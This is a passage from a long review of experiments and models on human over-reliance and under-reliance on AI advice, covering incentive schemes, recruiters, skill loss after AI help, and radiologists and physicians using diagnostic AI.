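According to *When Thinking Pays Off*, people may over-rely on AI because thinking takes effort and their pay doesn't reward it. A rational person accepts the AI's answer without working on the problem when

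AI's chance ≥ her chance − λ / (γ + β)

Here λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If she earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and values her effort at 1.2 pence, she will accept the answers of an AI that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus for solving the problem herself removes this gap if it equals the cost of her effort divided by her chance of success. If her chance is 60%, the bonus should be 2 pence.

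The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people could accept the AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for solving the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
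|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers per person, roughly | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI but hardly affected accuracy. The differences in accuracy were only about a tenth of a standard deviation and, with 60 people in each group, could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports them as highly significant. The targeted bonus helped most on images that people usually judge better than the AI, where accuracy was 57% instead of 50%, but even this gain is uncertain.

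The bonuses also created under-reliance. On images where the AI was better than people, acceptance of its answers fell from 73% to 52% with the targeted bonus and to 30% with the flat one. Accuracy on these images still rose, partly because some people chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. People entered the AI's answer after choosing to solve the image in 45% of cases with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus, though without a bonus they may simply have agreed with the AI.

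People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images, so they gave about one fewer right answer in five minutes than people without a bonus. An employer who cares about the number of cases handled might prefer the ordinary payment, while one who cares mostly about avoiding errors on cases that are hard for the AI might accept the slower pace.

### Requiring an answer first

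A simpler remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice, but this doesn't always prevent over-reliance. In the experiments of Srinivasan and Thomason, Li and colleagues, and Fregosi and colleagues, everyone answered first, and people still abandoned right answers after wrong advice. These experiments had no group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show whether answering first reduced over-reliance. Of the two direct comparisons described earlier, only *Thinking Twice* found a clear benefit, but its chatbot never made mistakes.

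Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgment, although clinicians have sometimes moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first.

The earlier finding in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that confident people resist advice comes from 27 students who answered visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, the students adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% if they had been most confident. Their overall accuracy before seeing the advice was only 37%, so many of the answers they kept must have been wrong. Accuracy rose to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then increased their confidence but not their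 accuracy.

### Help suited to the task

The same researchers then tested whether the best kind of support depends on the task. They gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each, and some students had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with between 53.5% and 60.5% for the groups with AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. Students with written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those with probabilities, but this difference narrowly missed significance.

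The result was different for verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Here 80 students worked with ChatGPT-5, again on six questions that it got right and four that it got wrong:

| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
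| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and the students who saw them were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. One possible reason is that a written argument about a written question is easier to check than a verbal description of a visual pattern. The probabilities were less useful because they were often very high for wrong answers, which made them a poor guide to which answers were right.

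The two experiments also used different AIs, so the type of task may not be the main cause of the difference. The visual puzzles came with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that sometimes needed help counting the shapes. A newer model might explain them better. The verbal experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how much the students gained from AI help overall. Even with the best explanations, the students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

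## Experiments on effort and skill

In the break-even and overlap models, a person's own ability stays fixed while the AI changes. But a person who expects good advice has less reason to check it, so a better AI could lead to worse decisions. If she stops practising, she may also become less accurate without the AI.

### A model of checking

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who decides whether to interview a candidate. The candidate is either good or bad, and an AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Scores for good candidates follow the density a × s^(a−1), where a is the AI's precision. This density favours high scores, and scores for bad candidates follow its mirror image. The scores are useless at a = 1 and become almost perfect as a grows.

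If half of all candidates are good, the chance that one with score s is good is:

P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can act on this chance or check the application herself, which takes effort C and always reveals the truth. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, checking is worth 1 − C. She therefore checks only when P is between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI.

A better AI moves P towards 0 or 1. Her unchecked decisions are then right more often, but she checks fewer candidates. Suppose C is 0.2. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, she checks 60% of candidates and misjudges 10% of the rest, so her overall accuracy is 96.0%. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, she checks 32% and misjudges 6% of the rest, so her overall accuracy is 95.9%.

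| AI alone | Recruiter, C = 0.1 | Recruiter, C = 0.2 | Recruiter, C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 93.7% |
| 75% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| 85% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 92.9% |
| 95% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.2% |

Decision accuracy follows a U-shape in every column, but the lowest point depends on how much effort checking takes. Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% lowers decision accuracy if checking takes little effort and raises it if checking takes a lot. The recruiter always gains from a better AI, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than any accuracy she loses. Her employer may put more weight on accuracy than she does.

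In this model, underrating the AI never makes her decisions worse, because it only leads her to check more, and Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that checking is perfect. Suppose instead that checking makes her right 72.3% of the time, the unaided accuracy of the recruiters in the experiment below, and that C is 0.1. She is then right 79% of the time with the 75% AI and 87% with the 85% AI. Her accuracy falls below 72.3% only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. So with realistic checking, the model gives little reason to expect the better of these two AIs to do harm.

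### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 resumes each. They had to pick candidates for a software job based only on mathematical ability. The resumes described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each resume had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Each recruiter worked with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They first judged four resumes alone and eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, and learned the correct answer each time. The main results come from the next 32 resumes, which recruiters judged without feedback. These results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The measures of effort were the time spent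 on each resume and the number of clicks, since recruiters had to click to reveal each part.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per resume | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per resume | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

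The claim that the worse AI led to better decisions is based on the second row, where the score gives more credit for confident right answers and penalises confident mistakes more. The difference between the two imperfect AIs on that score is borderline significant (p is about 0.05). The one-point difference in the share of right decisions could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5), and neither AI impaired the recruiters' decisions.

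The difference in time is much clearer, although clicks did not differ significantly. But the pattern doesn't fit the model well. People with the 85% AI spent about as long on each resume as people with no AI, so there is little sign that they put in less effort. The difference arose because people with the 75% AI spent 50% longer than people working alone, whereas in the model an AI can only reduce checking. Perhaps these recruiters spent the extra time deciding whether to believe advice they doubted. The extra time fell from 12.5 seconds per resume in the first half of the main task to 7.8 in the second.

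Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have gained more than ten points by copying its answers. Their main problem was overriding good advice, so making them more alert would not necessarily have helped. Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI did about as well as that AI alone.

The reported rates of following the AI are also odd. Combined with the accuracy figures, they imply that recruiters overrode about 95% of the mistakes made by the 75%-accurate AI, compared with about half of those made by the 85%-accurate AI. Overriding 95% of mistakes is remarkable for people who were right only 72.3% of the time without AI, so the measure may not capture simple agreement with the AI.

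### Different words for the two AIs

Collins also objects that the two AIs came with different descriptions. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well", had made "a few" mistakes and was right in the "vast majority" of cases. They read that the worse one had performed "well", had made "some" mistakes and was right in the "large majority" of cases. Collins suspects that the stated percentages had no effect and that any real effect came from the words.

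This objection does not undermine the finding that the two groups spent different amounts of time, because recruiters were assigned to the groups at random. It also only slightly weakens the theory, which is about what people believe. The theory still holds if warmer words make people expect better advice and check less.

The objection is much more serious for the practical conclusion that an employer may do better with a worse AI. If the descriptions caused the extra effort, an employer could buy the better AI and describe it more soberly. The eight practice resumes would have done little to correct a false impression, since on average one AI would be right on about 6 of them and the other on about 6.8. An experiment that paired each AI with each description would settle the question. Until then, the existing results are reasonable evidence that how an AI is presented affects effort, and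 weak evidence that a better AI lowers accuracy.

### When more help lowers output

Reduced effort may matter more over time, because people learn by working. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers whose output depends on their effort, their skill and the AI's help. For a worker of fixed skill, more help from a reliable AI never lowers output. She works until more effort is no longer worth the trouble, so additional help first replaces her effort. Once she is making no effort, further help raises output.

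The result changes when skill depends on effort. Workers move up a skill level at a rate that increases with effort, and move down at a constant rate as skills fade. More AI assistance reduces effort, which leaves fewer skilled workers in the long run.

For example, suppose that effort, skill and help simply add up. Each unit of the total produces one unit of output up to 10 and 0.9 units beyond that, and effort costs 0.95 per unit, so workers stop at 10. Novices have a skill of 0 and experts a skill of 10. Novices become experts at a rate equal to their effort, and experts become novices at a rate of 5. The long-run share of experts is then effort / (effort + 5):

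| AI help | Novice's effort | Share of experts | Expert's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 67% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 58% | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 44% | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 17% | 18.1 | 11.4 |

A novice always produces 10 in this table. More help makes each expert more productive but leaves fewer of them, and beyond about 6.3 units the loss of experts outweighs the gain, so output falls. Once help exceeds 10, nobody makes any effort, skill can't fall further, and output starts to rise again.

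The general condition compares two percentages. Let λ be the rate at which novices learn and D the extra output of an expert. With fast-fading skills, more help lowers output when:

percentage fall in λ > percentage rise in D

Aouad and colleagues prove that if this holds at the amount of AI help at which workers of some skill level stop making an effort, output falls as help approaches that amount. If skills barely fade, the problem disappears because almost everyone eventually becomes an expert. The problem is therefore more likely with advanced or newly learned skills than with basic ones.

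They also find that output can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose an AI sometimes fails completely, and workers choose their effort before they know whether it will. Making the AI more useful when it works, without making it fail less often, can reduce effort so much that the losses from failures exceed the gains. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the returns to extra input diminish.

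The model assumes that workers ignore how AI affects their future skills, but Aouad and colleagues find that more help can also lower output when workers plan ahead. The model identifies conditions under which more help lowers output, but it provides no evidence that real workplaces meet them.

### Working without the AI afterwards

If using AI changes people's skill, it also changes the unaided performance that serves as the baseline for comparison. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested for changes in skill in three randomised trials, which recruited 1,222 people and included the fraction experiment described earlier. In each trial, the AI group lost access to GPT-5 without warning before the last three problems, while a control group worked alone throughout. Sessions took about 13 to 15 minutes, so the AI group had access for roughly ten minutes or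 less.

The AI group did better while it had help. On the last three problems, it did worse:

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: control | Solved: after AI | Skipped: control | Skipped: after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial probably overestimates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI. They excluded 6 people from the AI group and 43 from the control group. The second trial tested everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six points.

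Researchers measured persistence by whether participants skipped problems, since wrong answers carried no penalty. The difference in skipping was not significant in the second trial. Participants in these trials did not earn more for right answers, so the results may not apply to work where giving up has negative consequences.

In the second trial, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't show that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group, and the AI can hardly have caused that difference. More able or motivated people probably used it less, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

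Missed practice could also explain much of the gap. The control group had just solved similar problems unaided, while many people in the AI group had not. A third group that did an unrelated task would show whether AI use made people worse or only stopped them from improving. The trials tested people immediately, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

### Logic puzzles with different amounts of help

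In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how much information the AI gave people. Their 132 participants had to use clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again for 8 minutes. For one group, the AI revealed the correct position of one object on request, and for another, the positions of three. The AI was always right, and each request lowered the person's score by a fifth of a point if they solved the puzzle.

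The experiment measured skill as correctly placed objects per minute. In the final phase, people who had been offered one position, the middle level of help, scored lower on average than people who had never had AI. People who had been offered three positions did about as well as those who had never had AI.

This suggests a non-monotonic effect but doesn't establish one. The drop from no help to one position has a p-value of 0.08, and the paper reports no test of the rise from one position to three. If the dip is real, one possible reason is that a single position sometimes repeated information already in the clues, so it interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. The hints in the chess study, by contrast, gave players information they might not have noticed.

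The average for three positions may also combine different effects on strong and weak participants. People who started above the median placed 5.19 objects per minute at the end, compared with 4.82 for similar people without AI. Those who started below it placed 2.63, compared with 3.36. The weaker participants asked for help more often and sooner. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, and the paper doesn't test whether the gap between strong and weak participants was really wider with AI.

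In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of puzzle in a separate experiment, and they cite the other paper as earlier work. They recruited 150 people and analysed data from 124. Every request revealed one position, but it deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

People at the lower price requested help about twice as often as those at the higher price. Their speed rose by 1.32 objects per minute from the first phase to the last, compared with 1.66 at the higher price and 1.95 without AI. The more easily people could get help, the less their speed improved. This relation is uncertain, since the difference between the lower price and no AI is significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. In the final phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had paid the lower price took longer.

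The time people spent thinking before asking for help predicted their improvement better than the number of requests did. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. But people chose when to ask, and the association is no longer clearly different from zero after controlling for the price they faced.

One of the two experiments varied the content of each answer and the other varied the price of asking, so they can't be compared on a single scale of help and don't contradict each other.

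### Repeating the AI's mistakes

People can also learn an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from images made of dark and light cells. The correct diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

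In an experiment with 199 people, the group with the AI misjudged 35% of these images, while the group without it misjudged 6%. After the AI was switched off, the first group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. In another experiment, one group misjudged 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards without it. A second group did the task alone first and misjudged only 7%, but despite this practice, their error rate rose to 37% when they started using the AI.

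People who had used the AI had apparently learned its specific mistake. Less practice or effort can't easily explain these errors, because the same people later misjudged only 1% or 2% of images with the colours reversed (60% dark and 40% light), which were just as hard. They were also more likely to apply the mistake to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Most people said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice (58% in one experiment and 81% in the other), so noticing that an AI makes mistakes is not enough to avoid adopting them.

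Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether such a warning helps. In their first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. These groups misjudged 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical images, respectively, with the AI, and 7%, 13% and 19% after it was removed. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group was significant, and only in the second half of the AI phase. The experiment therefore doesn't show that describing the same accuracy in different words changes behaviour. Such a result would have supported Collins's objection to the recruiter experiment.

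A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes worked better. In an experiment with 198 people, those who read the warning misjudged about 17% of the critical images with the AI and 14% afterwards, compared with 30% and 28% for those who did not. The warning did not significantly change how people classified the ambiguous images. In a third experiment, people who read the warning still made more errors than a group that never had the AI.

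The warning did no visible harm, because people could judge almost every image correctly without the AI. On a harder task, a warning might also lead people to reject advice they need, as it did when Li and colleagues warned people about an overconfident AI.

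## Experiments with doctors

Most people in the experiments above were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Doctors have years of practice and often know things about the patient that the AI does not, which should help them notice its mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; results first released in 2023).

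### Radiologists with and without AI

The radiologists read chest X-rays of real patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image to give a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

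Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two groups show how the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient changed with AI.

Few chest findings have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. These radiologists had seen the clinical history, which CheXpert did not have, so this standard puts the AI at some disadvantage.

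The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the experts' answer. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' answer. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

The AI's help had no effect on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Compared with working alone, the radiologists were more accurate with the AI when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, at roughly 20% to 60%. There were too few cases above 60% to draw a firm conclusion.

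AI help also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this second pattern would probably appear without AI, since a radiologist who is unusually confident on one reading will tend to be less confident on another. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

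Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how a radiologist revises her estimate. Let p be her probability without the AI, r her probability with it, and e the evidence she takes from the AI's prediction:

log(r / (1 − r)) = b × e + d × log(p / (1 − p))

For an ideal reader, b and d would both equal 1, and e would include only what the AI adds to her own reading. The researchers estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. The estimate for b is close to the trust weight of 0.285 that Kong and colleagues found for people using chatbots, although the two models define the weights differently.

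The radiologists' other mistake was correlation neglect. The model fits their answers best if they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In that case, the evidence they took from it was:

e = log(q / (1 − q)) − log(f / (1 − f))

Here q is the AI's probability and f is the share of all patients who have the finding. Suppose that 15% of patients have it, and that for one patient a radiologist puts the probability at 10% and the AI puts it at 40%. Since 40% is above 15%, she treats the prediction as evidence of disease, and her estimate rises to about 17%. About four of those seven points come from the AI's prediction, and the rest from giving her own reading slightly less than full weight. But if the AI was reacting to a faint shadow that she had already examined and dismissed, its prediction added no new information, and she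 should have stayed at 10%.

Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself. The radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the decision improves. Correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own information, can move her too far or in the wrong direction.

The researchers tested this by grouping readings according to what the theory predicted. In the 25% of readings where AI help should have improved the radiologist's estimate, the average gap between her probability and the experts' answer shrank by 9.5 percentage points. The gap grew by 4.2 points in the 22% where AI help should have moved her in the wrong direction, and by 3.2 points in the rest, where the theory makes no clear prediction. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these changes almost cancel out.

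### Giving each case to the AI or the doctor

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists were with its help. When its confidence was low, radiologists did best without seeing its prediction.

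The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much mistakes cost. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the researchers assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to radiologists grows to 51%, and they should read most of those without the AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should read far more cases with the AI's help. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would not change its decision.

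The estimates come from radiologists who saw every kind of case, and they might read the harder cases differently if they knew that the AI had already handled the easy ones. Hiding the AI's prediction doesn't always help, and made no clear difference in the fact-checking experiment. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a better AI would probably leave fewer uncertain cases for radiologists to read.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

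A much-quoted 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues seems to show far greater harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

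| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares accuracy after right and wrong AI suggestions, with no baseline for doctors working without AI. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice, and the table doesn't show how large each was. If these radiologists would have scored 50% alone, the gain and the loss were each about 30 points. If they would have scored 70%, the gain was about 10 points and the loss about 50.

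Across the 28 mammograms with right suggestions and the 12 with wrong ones, the inexperienced radiologists were accurate about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. If the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, the AI made a group's decisions worse overall only if that group would have scored higher without it. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions strongly influence even experienced radiologists, but it can't show whether they would have done better without the AI.

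A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did have an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The AI's failure to flag these cancers made readers more likely to miss them. But the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the study can't show the AI's net effect in normal screening.

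People may mislead doctors as easily as AI does. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Students and qualified radiographers

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers checked X-rays of arms and hands for injuries and other abnormalities, before and after AI help. Each participant judged three of 21 examinations, seeing the images first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence.

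The researchers chose an AI that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital images. They report that it was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, although their group averages fit a count of 13. Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong:

| | Students, alone | Students, with AI | Radiographers, alone | Radiographers, with AI |
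|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | 68.6% | 64.3% |
| Overall | 49.9% | 54.3% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

According to the break-even formula, the AI had to be correct about 42% of the time to help the students and about 23% of the time to help the radiographers. The AI was weak, but its accuracy exceeded both thresholds.

The true thresholds are probably higher, because the "alone" figures come from judgements of single images, while the "with AI" figures come from judgements of a whole examination after seeing every view. A fracture may be visible from only some angles, so seeing every view should raise accuracy by itself. The study therefore probably overstates the gain from right advice and understates the loss from wrong advice. The unaided scores were also very low for a yes-or-no question, perhaps because 43% of participants used a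 mobile phone.

### Whether novices gain and lose most

If novices and experts followed advice equally often, novices would gain more from it and lose less, because they make more mistakes on their own. Novices lose more than experts only if they are more likely to follow wrong advice.

The students seem to have been more willing than the radiographers to follow the AI. They said its verdict had changed their mind in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for the radiographers. They lost more when the AI was wrong (9.6 points against 4.3) and gained slightly less when it was right (13.0 points against 14.7). These differences are uncertain, since the study was small and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

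On the mammograms, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points more accurate when the AI's suggestion was right than when it was wrong, compared with 37 points for very experienced radiologists. The larger gap could mean that inexperienced radiologists gained more from right suggestions, lost more from wrong ones, or both.

Studies in which the AI is always right can show only the gains from its advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency doctors X-rays on which the AI made no mistakes. When the doctors had missed a small collapsed lung, the AI's alert led them to order a CT scan in 62% of cases. Earlier studies that Cırıl and colleagues cite found larger gains for junior readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists also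 agree with wrong advice more often.

Among qualified doctors, experience seems to matter less. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of the radiologists in their experiment in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited from AI. This is compatible with the evidence about students, because the radiologists were all professionals already. But a hospital could not safely assume that its senior radiologists will use an AI well.

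### Physicians with language models

A language model can explain its diagnosis and answer questions about it, which might help doctors judge whether it is right. In an early randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

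Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes another trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnoses whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

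Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a model that cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer and sources and could revise their own answer. Everyone followed this order, so the study was not a randomised trial. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the model's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians were still less accurate than the model after seeing its answers.

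The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their accuracy rose from about 73% to 90% when the model was right and fell from about 52% to 34% when it was wrong. By these figures, the model had to be right about 53% of the time to avoid lowering their overall accuracy.

Citations seem to have made the model's advice more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's right answer 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34% when they didn't. Those who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice 35% of the time when they thought a source supported that advice, and 92% when they didn't. The last two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The supporting sources were also not randomly assigned, so a physician may have judged a source favourably because the model's answer had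 already convinced her.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on using AI and checking its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

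Physicians whose AI recommendations were unchanged scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians did so.

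Like the mammogram experiment, this trial had no unaided group, so it can't show that the flawed advice was worse than none. It also reports no score for the AI alone. The training did not prevent the harm, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether training reduced it.

*AI Consilium* also describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the effect.

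### Good suggestions that doctors leave out

Other doctors lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues later expanded their 2025 study, *First, do NOHARM*, with a randomised trial of 101 American generalist physicians, who wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests to specialists. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions in each case, and an automated grader gave credit for appropriate actions and deducted it for harmful or missing ones.

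Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still lower than leading models alone. They sent few messages to GPT-5.4 and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. That would have been complementarity, at least compared with the advice they received.

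Some of the gap between the physicians' and the models' scores may reflect how much they wrote down rather than how well they judged the cases. The grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, and many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up. A busy doctor may leave these out of a written plan because they seem obvious or someone else will handle them.

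## Studies of AI advice in real use

Most of the doctors in these experiments judged written cases or old images, so their mistakes didn't put patients at risk as they could in real use. In real use, the cases that matter can also be very rare. Breast screening finds cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time, so screening researchers report cancers found and false alarms instead of overall accuracy.

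People also use a real tool for months or years, long enough to learn from it or to lose skill. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another study, after doctors started using AI routinely, the share in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study compared two periods and had no control group, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall.

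### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

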